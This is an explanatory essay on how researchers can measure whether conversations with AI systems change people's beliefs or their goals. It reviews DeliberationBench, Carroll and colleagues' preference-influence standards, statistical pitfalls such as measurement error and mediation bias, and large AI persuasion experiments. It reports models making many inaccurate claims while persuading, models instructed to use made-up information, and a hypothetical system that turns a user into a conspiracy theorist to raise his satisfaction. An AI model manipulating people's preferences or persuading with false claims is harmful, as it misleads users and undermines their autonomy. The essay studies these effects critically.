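The choice of reference also rests on assumptions. The researchers write that a natural course would ideally be that of a user who could see and take in everything available, and they use random recommendations as a substitute. This removes the recommender's influence over the selection, but not the influence of whoever chose the available articles. If most of those articles are about getting promoted, most of a random selection will be too. The method also penalises changes a user would be glad of, such as a taste for opera that she would never have acquired from a random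 feed.

Carroll and colleagues use "preferences" to mean whatever drives a user's choices at the moment. They expect real users' preferences to change through changes in their beliefs about the world, but their measure doesn't separate changed beliefs from changed goals.

### Deliberation as a standard

Distance from a natural course measures how much a system changed people, and Carroll and colleagues treat a large distance as a reason to look more closely. Another approach compares the change with what would have resulted from a process that most people consider fair.

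*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the deliberative poll as that process, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens on policy proposals and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the proposals in small groups, where others may disagree with them, and question competing experts. Afterwards they answer the same survey again. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 of these polls.

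Hewitt and colleagues used four American deliberative polls, held between 2019 and 2023 with a total of 2,460 participants. Three, from a series called America in One Room, covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, and voting. The fourth, the Meta Community Forum, covered how AI chatbots should behave. The researchers took 65 proposals on 12 topics from these polls, leaving out subjects such as immigration, where the relevant facts had since changed.

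They then recruited 4,088 people in the United States and randomly assigned each one a topic and one of six AI models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1). Participants rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10, talked to the model and rated the proposals again. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, for ten minutes on average, and the other quarter talked about travel.

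*DeliberationBench* included a travel chat because half the topics concerned chatbots, and using one might itself change people's views about them. According to the supplement, the models in the travel group were told to discuss only travel, in case participants brought up the policy questions they had just answered. The models in the main group were told only not to reveal which model they were, and had no instruction to persuade.

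About 44% of those who discussed a policy topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings differed from the earlier ones by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions. These two averages compare people only with their own earlier answers and ignore the direction of change, so they include ordinary inconsistency as well as influence.

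The main test compared average shifts across proposals to see whether talking to an AI model tended to raise support for the same proposals as a poll had. It did, both for the political proposals (*p* = 0.02) and for the chatbot proposals (*p* = 0.01), where *p* is the chance of an association at least this strong if there were really none. The travel group showed no clear association (*p* = 0.46 and 0.26). This gives some reassurance that the association came from discussing the topic, but the travel group was only a third as large as the other, so an association there would have been harder to detect. The *p*-values also don't measure how strong an association is.

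After the AI conversations, the standard deviation of people's ratings rose by 0.11 points on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions, whereas the original polls had reduced it by 0.13. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but was about the same after the AI conversations as before (+0.03, *p* = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that users may hear more of what they want to hear from models than they would from people with opposing views, but they didn't test this. The increase in spread didn't differ clearly from the change in the travel group (*p* = 0.07), so the AI conversations may not have caused it.

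The six models had much the same influence, although participants found some of them more enjoyable, accurate and compelling than others.

### The case for a fair process, and its limits

Hewitt and colleagues want a standard that people can accept even if they disagree about taxes. People only have to decide whether a deliberative poll is a legitimate way for opinion to move, not which way an AI system should move opinion on a wealth tax. Hewitt and colleagues argue that the process is nonpartisan, that participants learn things they wouldn't otherwise have encountered, and that participants change their minds mainly because they recognise reasons they endorse.

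Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt name the assumptions behind this in a later essay, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* The first is that changes in the polls come mostly from good influences, such as new information and reflection. The second is that another random sample of citizens would have moved in roughly the same way. They regard a zero or negative association as a warning that calls for investigation, but they don't claim that a perfect match would be best, and they don't want developers to train models to match the polls. If an AI system supplied better information than the experts did, a mismatch would count in its favour.

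A model and a poll could move opinion in the same direction through different processes. For example, a model could raise support for nuclear power with a false claim about waste, while a poll raised it with a sound one. Kroner Dale and colleagues accept this and recommend separate tests of whether models leave users with true beliefs and represent different viewpoints fairly. The widening spread of opinion also gives some reason to suspect that the processes differ.

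A more basic problem here is that deliberation may change people's goals as well as their beliefs. One of the proposals would give every adult $1,000 a month. A participant in a poll might come to support it because an expert explained what it would do to poverty. Or she might sit next to a man who skips meals to pay his rent, and come to care more about people like him. Her rating of the proposal rises in both cases. If a conversation with an AI also raises it, the AI may have changed her beliefs where the poll changed her goals, or the reverse.

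Defenders of the standard can reply that becoming more concerned about other people after meeting them is a good way to change. They may be right, and the standard may still help to judge whether an influence is acceptable, but it can't show whether anyone's goals changed. For that, researchers would have to measure beliefs and importance weights in the polls as well as in the conversations. The comparison also isn't available for the woman deciding whether to take the job, because there is no deliberative poll about her decision.

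### Approval by the earlier or the later self

The woman could judge the influence herself. If she now cares more about her career, a researcher can ask whether she approves of the change. But the conversation may have changed the values she judges by, so the researcher has to decide whether to use her judgment from before the conversation or after it.

Carroll and colleagues show in their 2024 paper that a user's earlier and later preferences can disagree in either direction about an AI system's influence. In their example, Bob doesn't want the system to show him conspiracy theories, even if he would later come to like them. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, approves of what it did and wants more. Judged by his preferences at the time, the first exposure scores −100 points and each later one scores +100, so a system that maximises his moment-to-moment satisfaction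 comes out ahead by the third exposure.

In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it. An AI system could encourage him to pursue it. His earlier self would approve, but his later self would hate living as a poet and would object.

Neither a user's earlier self nor their later self can reliably judge an AI's influence. If the later self decides, any influence is acceptable as long as the user ends up pleased with the result, which encourages manipulation. Letting the earlier self decide would keep people from outgrowing their initial preferences. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, a system that served those preferences would pull him back to the conspiracy theory every time he had doubts.

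Altogether, Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, including the preferences a person would have developed without the system. They find that each one either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be of much use. The most cautious requires unanimity:

$$EU_\theta(\text{advice}) \ge EU_\theta(\text{no action}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Each *θ* is a state of mind the person could end up in, and *EU* is how good the expected results look from that state. Advice passes only if the person's present self and every possible later self consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. Even this standard compares advice with inaction, which is hard to define.

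We can't tell from the structure of an example which self is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can look welcome in a different story with the same numbers. If the story were about piano practice instead of conspiracy theories, many people would side with the Bob who has learned to love it.

Their states of mind include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and separating these makes some cases easier. Bob's later approval rests on beliefs that are presumably false. Hume's test applies to him because he might well stop approving if he learned that the theories were wrong. A researcher can therefore discount his approval without choosing between two sets of goals. The would-be poet's preferences, both earlier and later, are harder to discount because he already accepted that poetry might not make him happy.

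It makes sense for a study of advice to ask participants, both before and after the conversation, whether they approve of a change in their priorities. Beforehand, they could say whether they would be glad to end up caring more about their careers, or less. Afterwards, those whose priorities changed could see the facts the AI system left out and then say whether they are glad of the change. People in the comparison group whose priorities changed should answer the same question, since most people may approve of whatever they have come to care about, with or without an adviser.

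## Analysing the results without mistaking error for changed goals

Once researchers have measured participants' goals and beliefs before and after an experiment, the basic estimate is still the change in the advised group minus the change in the comparison group. This removes anything that affects both groups equally.

The comparison group's scores can change more than one would expect. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, participants answered the values questionnaire a third time, after a task in which nobody used AI. Between the second and third questionnaires, the balance toward personal values fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points in the three groups that had talked to an AI system, and rose by 0.11 points in the comparison group, which had read a text. The gap between the AI groups and the comparison group therefore narrowed by 0.31 to 0.37 points, and the comparison group's rise accounted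 for about a third of that.

A common mistake is to test each group's change separately and conclude that the advice worked because only the advised group's interval excludes zero. Suppose the advised group's rating of career importance rises by 0.30 points (95% interval 0.05 to 0.55) and the comparison group's by 0.15 (−0.10 to 0.40). The difference between the two changes is 0.15, with an interval from about −0.20 to 0.50, which is very weak evidence that the advice had an effect.

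Regression to the mean can also look like an effect of the advice. An unusually high or low score is partly luck, and the luck seldom repeats. If ratings average 5 and 70% of the variation between people reflects real differences, those who scored 2 the first time will average about 2.9 the second time, even if their goals have not changed. A researcher who recruited only people with low ambition scores would therefore see those scores rise. A comparison group recruited in the same way would show the same rise, so comparing the two groups still gives a sound estimate of the advice's effect. But a claim that the advice had the most effect on those who cared least to begin with is unreliable if it rests on the advised group alone.

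The advised group can also, by chance, have lower starting scores than the comparison group, in which case regression to the mean will exaggerate its rise. Researchers deal with this by including each person's starting score in the statistical model. Rahman and colleagues did so as a check, and their result didn't change.

### The leftover is not a measure of goals

After finding an effect on attitudes, a researcher may estimate how much of it new beliefs can explain and call the rest "changed goals". This shortcut is appealing mainly because it doesn't require measuring goals.

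Suppose a conversation affects everyone in a study as it affected the woman in the first version of her story. Their goals stay the same, but their belief about what the move would do to the relationship rises by 4 points, from −6 to −2. That belief has a weight of 0.5, so their attitudes rise by 2 points.

The researcher doesn't know the weight. She estimates it from how closely attitudes follow beliefs among people in the same group. Her belief question has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in the answers reflects real differences between people and the rest is error, such as careless clicking. Some people who appear hopeful about the partner are no more hopeful than anyone else, and their attitudes are no warmer. The link between belief and attitude therefore looks weaker than it is:

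$$\text{estimated weight} = \text{true weight} \times \text{reliability} = 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$$

The average rise of 4 points is still about right, because random errors cancel out across a group. So she calculates that beliefs explain 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 of the 2 points, and attributes the other 0.6, almost a third of the effect, to a change of goals that never took place.

Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, describe the same bias in evaluations of health programmes. If a factor is measured with a reliability of 0.8, which many researchers consider acceptable, the estimate of the effect through that factor is about 20% too small, and the estimate of the remaining effect is too large.

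Studies of advice often analyse changes in scores, which may be less reliable than a questionnaire's published figure suggests. If a belief scale has a reliability of 0.8 each time and people's two scores correlate at 0.6, the reliability of the difference is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. An analyst would then attribute half of the 2 points to goals.

A bigger sample makes this problem worse, because measurement error can produce a real pattern in the data, and more data makes researchers surer of the false link. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. When they controlled for the recorded temperature, the link between ice cream and deaths vanished. When they controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt,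 with a reliability of 0.4, a correlation of 0.33 remained. This false link was statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions. *The trouble with triples* similarly concludes that error in any set of three variables will make it look as though one variable carries only part of the effect between the other two, whatever the true causes.

### Shrinking the leftover

The simplest remedy is to ask several questions about each belief. Westfall and Yarkoni put the reliability of a typical single question at about 0.4 and that of six comparable questions together at about 0.8. Six questions about the partner's prospects may bore participants, but with only one, more than half of the belief effect could be mistaken for a change in goals.

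Researchers can also correct for the error that remains. In the simple case they divide the estimated weight by the reliability, and 0.35 / 0.7 gives back the true 0.5. Models with several questions per belief can estimate the reliability and make the correction in one step. If there is only one question, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend trying a range of assumed reliabilities. For the invented study, that gives:

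| Assumed reliability | Corrected weight | Points explained by beliefs | Points left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.35 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 1.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 2.33 | −0.33 |

Anyone who wants to report changed goals from these data has to argue that the reliability is well above 0.7. *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* shows how much the assumed reliability can change an estimate. Its estimate of the association between people's sense of mastery and their later flourishing was 0.201 assuming perfect measurement, 0.287 assuming a reliability of 0.7 and 0.502 assuming a reliability of 0.4.

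Corrected estimates are usually less precise, and Schuler and colleagues note that a researcher may sometimes prefer the biased but more precise figure. That is a poor choice here, because the bias favours the conclusion being tested.

Estimating the weight from a group that received only the plain facts also avoids the problem, because random error cancels out in the group's average changes. If the facts raised the belief by an average of 3 points and attitudes by 1.5, the weight is 1.5/3, or 0.5, however noisy the question is.

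These corrections can't account for beliefs that researchers didn't ask about. Suppose the AI system also convinced people that the new city is friendly. If that belief rose by 2 points and had a weight of 0.3, it would add 0.6 points to their attitudes, as much as the measurement error did, and even a perfectly reliable question about the partner wouldn't reveal it. Besides asking participants an open question about other outcomes, researchers should read a sample of the conversations and add the most common claims to the next study's questionnaire. Even then, the leftover is only a reason to look for changed goals, and researchers would have to measure the goals to find evidence that they changed.

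### Mediation analysis

Mediation analysis splits an effect into the part that runs through a measured factor, called the mediator, and the part that doesn't. Here the mediator is a belief. The first part is called the indirect effect and the second the direct effect.

Imai, Keele and Tingley (2010), in *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis*, define these effects by asking what would have happened otherwise. Write *Y*(1, *M*₁) for a person's attitude after the conversation, with the beliefs the conversation gives her, and *Y*(0, *M*₀) for her attitude without it. Between them is an imaginary case, *Y*(1, *M*₀), in which she has the conversation but keeps the beliefs she would have had without it. Then

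$$\underbrace{Y(1,M_1)-Y(0,M_0)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{Y(1,M_1)-Y(1,M_0)}_{\text{indirect}} + \underbrace{Y(1,M_0)-Y(0,M_0)}_{\text{direct}}$$

When both the woman's beliefs and her weights changed, her attitude went from −1 to 2.2. With her new weights and old beliefs, it would have been 1, so the direct effect is 2 and the indirect effect is 1.2. If we instead combine her new beliefs with her old weights, the direct effect is 1.2 and the indirect effect is 2. The results differ because of the product term in the earlier decomposition. Imai and colleagues recommend estimating the effects both ways when the two may differ.

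Researchers can't observe the imaginary case, so they have to infer it from other people, which requires two assumptions. The first is that nothing unmeasured influences both who gets the advice and how they respond. Random assignment satisfies the first assumption. The second is that, among people who got the same advice and were alike on everything the researchers recorded beforehand, nothing unmeasured influences both belief and attitude. Random assignment doesn't satisfy the second, because the researchers assigned people to conversations, not to beliefs.

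Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, explains the difficulty with two students. Alexa's class was chosen at random to have weekly quizzes and Siri's wasn't, yet both students studied for 28 hours. Siri studied that long without the quizzes, so she probably likes mathematics more and will do better in the exam. Comparing students who studied equally long therefore makes the quizzes look harmful.

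The same thing happens with the job offer. Suppose two people both give the partner a 65% chance of finding work, one after talking to the AI system and the other without advice. The unadvised person is probably more adventurous, someone who expects moves to turn out well and likes the idea of moving anyway. So when the researcher compares people with equal beliefs, the advised and unadvised are no longer alike, even though they were randomly assigned to their groups.

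Here the bias usually runs in the opposite direction from measurement error. Adventurousness raises both belief and attitude, so the estimated weight comes out too high. If it came out at 0.7, the change in beliefs would predict a 2.8-point rise in attitude when the actual rise was 2, and the researcher would conclude that the conversation had turned people's goals against the move by 0.8. This bias probably affected the results for the college students, whose expected earnings predicted their choice of subject much better than their revised expectations did. The two biases could cancel, but a researcher can't tell whether they have.

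A companion paper, *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010), proves that the data contain no information about whether the second part of the assumption holds. Researchers can, however, calculate how badly it would have to fail to overturn their result. Imai and colleagues did this for an experiment with 1,801 unemployed people, some of whom attended workshops on finding work. The workshops seemed to reduce depression very slightly by making people more confident about the search. The size of the failure is measured by the correlation between whatever else affects confidence and whatever else affects depression, which is zero if the assumption holds. A correlation of −0.165 would have been enough to reduce the indirect effect to zero among those offered the workshops. In another study, the correlation would have had to reach 0.48. There is no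 agreed threshold, but the first result is clearly more fragile.

This calculation covers only common causes that existed before the advice, not ones that the conversation creates. For example, a pleasant conversation might put people in a good mood, which makes them more hopeful about the partner and also keener on the job.

According to Schuler and colleagues, two reviews found that fewer than 5% of mediation studies included any sensitivity analysis. Another found that more than half measured the mediator and the outcome at the same time, so it is unclear which influenced the other. Even if a study of advice were done perfectly, its direct effect would still include the effects of unlisted beliefs and a wish to please the researcher, along with any change in goals.

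### How many people a study needs

A study that compares the average scores of two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, at the usual 5% level, if the number of people in each group is about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. This gives about 98 people per group for a *d* of 0.4 and about 39,200 for a *d* of 0.02, because an effect one twentieth the size needs 400 times as many people. An effect that small could still matter if millions of people got the same advice.

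Measuring people beforehand can reduce these numbers, but it depends on how closely their two scores agree and on what the researcher does with the first one. For a *d* of 0.4, the group sizes are:

| Correlation between first and second score | Later scores only | Subtract the first score | Include the first score in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 98 | 59 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 98 | 118 | 82 |

When a questionnaire gives inconsistent scores, subtracting the first score from the second is worse than ignoring the first, because the difference contains the error from both. The better default in a randomised experiment is to include the first score in the statistical model and estimate from the data how much to adjust for it.

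Small studies can also exaggerate effects. If a study has 50 people per group and compares only their later scores, a difference has to reach a *d* of about 0.4 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.2, every significant result in the expected direction will be about twice the true effect or more, and journals are most likely to publish those results.

### When "no significant shift" means no shift

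The same formula, rearranged, gives the smallest effect that a study had a good chance of detecting. With 50 people per group, this is a *d* of about 0.56. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the largest gap between the effects of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini was 0.145 scale points, and the smallest gap they could reliably have detected was 0.372. They found no clear difference between the three, but they could have missed a fairly large one.

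To show that a shift is absent or too small to matter, researchers need an equivalence test. They first set the limits of a negligible effect, say a *d* between −0.1 and 0.1. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject an effect below −0.1 and one to reject an effect above 0.1. Both succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those limits. An estimate of 0.02 with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09 passes. The same estimate with an interval from −0.30 to 0.34 fails, but this shows only that the study was too small. An estimate of 0.06 with an interval from 0.03 to 0.09 also passes, because the effect is negligible even though it is clearly above zero.

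An equivalence test with limits of ±0.1 standard deviations needs about 1,700 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing if the true effect is zero. Most experiments on values have had far fewer.

An equivalence test is easy to pass if its limits are wide. Before their main study, Rahman and colleagues used equivalence tests to check that their three short versions of the values questionnaire gave similar scores, with limits of half a scale point. The effects they later reported were smaller, at 0.31 to 0.43 points. Their conclusions don't depend on the test, because they rotated the versions evenly across the groups and adjusted for any differences. But in a study with no comparison group that gave everyone one version before the advice and another afterwards, a difference between the versions as large as these effects could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

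### Many outcomes, and shifts that cancel out

If researchers test all nineteen values separately and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 62%. They can avoid most of this risk by naming a single main outcome in advance, as Rahman and colleagues did with the balance between personal and social values.

For the other outcomes they used Holm's method, which sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. Once one fails, all the larger ones fail too. With three tests and *p*-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, the first passes (0.01 is below 0.017) and the second fails (0.03 is above 0.025). The third therefore fails as well, although 0.04 would have been significant if it were the only test.

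Opposite shifts that cancel out in the average can still show up in the spread of scores. Suppose a conversation makes half the participants care one point more about their careers and the other half one point less. If the shifts were unrelated to where people started, a standard deviation of 1.5 would rise to about 1.8. Researchers should therefore compare the spread in the study's two groups as well as the averages, although changes in spread are harder to detect. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, a clear difference in spread appeared only at the final questionnaire, when the averages no longer differed.

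Spread doesn't show who moved in which direction. To find that out, researchers have to predict the split beforehand and test whether the effect differs between the groups. They might predict, for example, that people who already lean toward the job will become more ambitious and the others less so.

Effects can also cancel within one person. Imai and colleagues point out that a total effect may be near zero because the direct and indirect effects run in opposite directions. Good news about the partner might make the woman keener on the job while the conversation makes her care less about her career, leaving her attitude to the offer unchanged.

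### A checklist for published claims

When a study claims that AI changed people's values, a reader can ask:

- Did the researchers measure goals, or did they measure attitudes and call the unexplained part goals?
- Did chance decide who got the advice, and what did the other group get instead?
- Is the headline figure a difference between the two groups' changes, or only the advised group's change?
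- How reliable were the belief questions, and does the result survive a lower assumed reliability?
- Which beliefs could the advice have changed that nobody asked about?
- If the study used mediation analysis, how strong would a hidden common cause have to be to overturn it?
- How many outcomes did the researchers test, and which one did they name in advance?
- If they found no shift, how large a shift could they have missed?
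- Did they look for people moving in opposite directions?
- How long after the advice did they measure, and did the change show up in any other decision?

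## What persuasion experiments show about information and attitudes

The best-known evidence on how AI systems change minds comes from experiments on politics. Participants rate their agreement with a policy, discuss it with an AI system instructed to persuade them, and then rate their agreement again. The main finding is that AI systems persuade largely by supplying many factual claims. This gives some support to the idea that they change people's beliefs and leave their goals alone, but none of the experiments measured goals.

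### Eight ways to argue for a policy

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant answered three questions, on scales from 0 to 100, about one of 707 political positions. Those in the main groups then discussed that position with one of 19 AI models, for nine minutes on average, and answered the questions again. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference in average agreement between the main and comparison groups afterwards.

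The model received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The basic one was only to be as persuasive as it could. Another was to present plenty of facts and evidence. In moral reframing, the model had to show that the position fitted moral values its audience already held. In deep canvassing, a method campaigners use on doorsteps, it had to draw out the participant's own views before arguing. Three other instructions were to tell stories, to give evidence that other people agreed, and to use techniques from debates in the British Parliament. The last described all these strategies and let the model choose.

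Conversations raised agreement by 8.34 points with the basic instruction and by 10.60 points, or 27% more, with the instruction to use facts. The next-best strategy beat the basic instruction by 1.37 points, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. A month after the first experiment, participants who had talked to GPT-4o still showed 36% of the immediate effect in one set of conversations and 42% in another.

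A revised version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), appeared in *Science*. In its accepted manuscript, Hackenburg and colleagues warn against reading the ranking too broadly. These AI models were less persuasive when they used moral reframing and deep canvassing, but a human canvasser might do better with them, for instance if people find AI less empathic.

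### How the claims were counted

To measure information density, the researchers had GPT-4o list every fact-checkable claim in the persuading models' messages. It found 466,769 claims, an average of 0.7 per message and 5.6 per conversation. Another version of GPT-4o, with web search, then rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100.

Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages and rated their accuracy. Their counts correlated with the model's at 0.87 and their accuracy ratings at 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Agreement is probably lower on ordinary messages, which contain one claim or none, because the researchers chose messages spread evenly between 0 and 10 claims, and correlations tend to be higher over such a wide range.

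The researchers then averaged the number of claims and the level of agreement for each of the eight instructions. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of agreement (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). Only the instructions were randomly assigned, so comparing individual conversations would have run into the problem that Fresh and Shin describe. With only eight instructions to compare, the estimated correlation between claims and agreement was imprecise (0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99).

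The study's most quoted finding is that information density explained 44% of the variability in persuasive effects. The experimental conditions differed in the model, its training, its instructions and whether it knew anything about the participant. Hackenburg and colleagues first predicted information density, measured as the average number of claims, for each condition. They then used that number to predict people's attitudes and compared the result with the best prediction they could make from the conditions directly. Predictions based on the number of claims achieved 44% of the possible improvement, or 75% when they included only models that AI companies had trained for general use.

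The 44% describes differences between conditions, so it doesn't mean that claims explain 44% of the differences between people or of the 10.60 points.

One of the study's results suggests that the number of claims explains only part of the persuasive effect. In the second experiment, the researchers gave some open models a helper that picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised agreement by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The helper may have picked better claims, or replies that were better in some other way.

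The revision for *Science* hardly changed the numbers. The effects of the instructions, the 0.30 points per claim, the 44% and the one-month results are the same in both versions. These figures moved slightly:

| | Preprint | *Science* manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between claims and agreement across instructions | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Effect of the most persuasive conversations on people who had disagreed | 26.5 points | 26.1 points |
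| Claims per conversation in the most persuasive conversations | 22.1 | 22.5 |
| Share of those claims rated inaccurate | 29.7% | 30.0% |

The "most persuasive conversations" are the 500 that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, given their conditions. Their effect across all participants was 15.9 points. The *Science* manuscript adds a second measure of information, how much participants felt they had learned, and reports that it was also positively associated with persuasion.

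Newer models may make far more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused a persuasion prompt and 60 of the positions with a newer model, and counted 2.01 claims per message. The earlier figure of 0.7 is an average across many models and instructions, so the comparison is loose.

### More claims, less accuracy

The claims were fairly accurate overall, with the checking model scoring 81% of them above 50. But the conditions that produced the most claims tended to produce the least accurate ones. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

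False claims don't seem to explain why these conversations were persuasive. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, with no clear effect on persuasion (−0.73 points, *p* = 0.157). The small change in accuracy makes this a weak test. But across all conditions, a higher number of inaccurate claims didn't predict more persuasion either, after the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims.

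False claims offer a chance to learn about goals. Researchers ought to correct them at the end of such a study anyway, and asking participants again whether they agree after the correction would add a retraction test with almost no extra work.

### Slowing the AI system down

If claims are what persuade people, an AI system that can make only a few of them should be much less persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in a contest between AI models and people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants discussed one of ten British policies by text, without being told whether their partner was human. The AI models were told to use facts. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The comparison group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

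The AI models beat the debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the policies and each spent about eight hours preparing. For a second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back and trained with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still lost by 4.1 points.

The researchers then limited some of the AI models to the debaters' pace. Instead of sending 294 words in under a second, these models sent about 55 words after waiting about 92 seconds. Their lead over the trained debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6), and they made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only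 6 or 7 points.

This experiment comes closer than any other here to varying the amount of information directly, but the limit removed more than claims, since a 55-word message also has less room to explain a claim, give an example or dwell on whichever consideration favours the policy. With about 25 fewer claims, the effect fell by 4.2 points, or 0.17 points per claim, well below the 0.30 in the earlier study. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and policies, but it would make sense if the thirtieth claim in a conversation added less than the fifth.

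Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. Counting only accurate claims lowered this to 75%. Participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, as the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05).

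Most of the effect was gone five to ten months later. Among the participants who answered again, the AI models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Taking the facts away

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed the facts almost completely. Their participants were 2,193 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory, such as that the moon landings were faked. Each of them described the theory, an AI model restated it in a sentence, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it was true. The model then argued against it. In the first experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the procedure at a time, and five of the variations concerned the conversation itself:

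| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard version, with reasons and evidence | 10.9 points |
| The model informs and doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 points |
| The model keeps its replies short | 13.8 points |
| Participants hear beforehand that the model will try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Participants hear that the conversation is a debate | 11.9 points |
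| The model persuades without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 points |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard one. It had 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the standard version. The model's messages still described the theory as false, but they used analogies, stories and emotional appeals instead, such as asking people to think of the victims of the September 11 attacks.

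The short replies contained about a third fewer claims than the standard ones but were not detectably less persuasive, which seems to conflict with the finding that more claims persuade better. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so it might have missed a moderate loss of persuasion. Costello and colleagues also suggest that the right evidence may matter more than the amount. Someone who doubts the moon landings because the flag seemed to wave may need only one fact, that a rod along the top held it out. A policy has many consequences, so many facts could change someone's view of it.

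In a second experiment, 903 people either had the full conversation, read a single message written for their theory, or had an unrelated conversation. The single message had about 79% of the full conversation's effect. Belief fell by only 1.4 points after the unrelated conversation.

These results show that AI systems can change firmly held beliefs, mostly through evidence and argument. They are much weaker evidence about goals, because the outcome was belief in a factual statement. Whether someone believes that people landed on the moon, for example, shouldn't depend on their priorities. An appeal to empathy gives people little reason to change such a belief, so its failure here doesn't show that it would fail to change what they care about. Costello and colleagues also acknowledge that the instruction removed evidence, sources and reasoning together, so the experiment can't show which of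 them mattered.

### The case that beliefs changed

Together, the three studies make a reasonable case that AI systems persuade mostly by changing beliefs. When instructions were randomly assigned, facts worked best. Conversations with few or no facts had much smaller effects, and in several comparisons, people who felt they had learned more also changed their attitudes more.

The small benefit of personalisation fits this explanation too. If a model persuaded people by playing on their individual priorities, it should gain a lot from knowing who they are. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial view and reasons for it, and in some cases also details such as age, education and politics. This added only 0.43 points on average. The same facts seem to move most people in roughly the same way. (The models didn't get a measure of each person's values, which might have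 helped them more.)

The contest with human persuaders provides similar evidence. The persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, open questions or their partner's values than on facts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found these conversations no more persuasive than the others. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, and may have used stories when they had few facts to offer.

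I would guess from this evidence that new beliefs explain most of the change in attitudes, but none of the studies on policies asked participants what they thought a policy would do or how much they cared about each effect.

### What agreement with a policy leaves open

Agreement with a policy is an attitude, and even a conversation containing only facts can change both the beliefs behind that attitude and how much weight a person gives them.

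Suppose a participant is asked whether the government should let asylum seekers work. She thinks it would help the economy a little (+2) but would encourage more people to come, which she considers bad (−4). She gives each consideration a weight of 0.5, so her attitude is −1. The AI model then makes 25 claims, nearly all about the economy. She now rates the economic effect at +3. After ten minutes on the subject, she also gives the economy a weight of 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for the other consideration. Her attitude is now 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−4) = +0.2.

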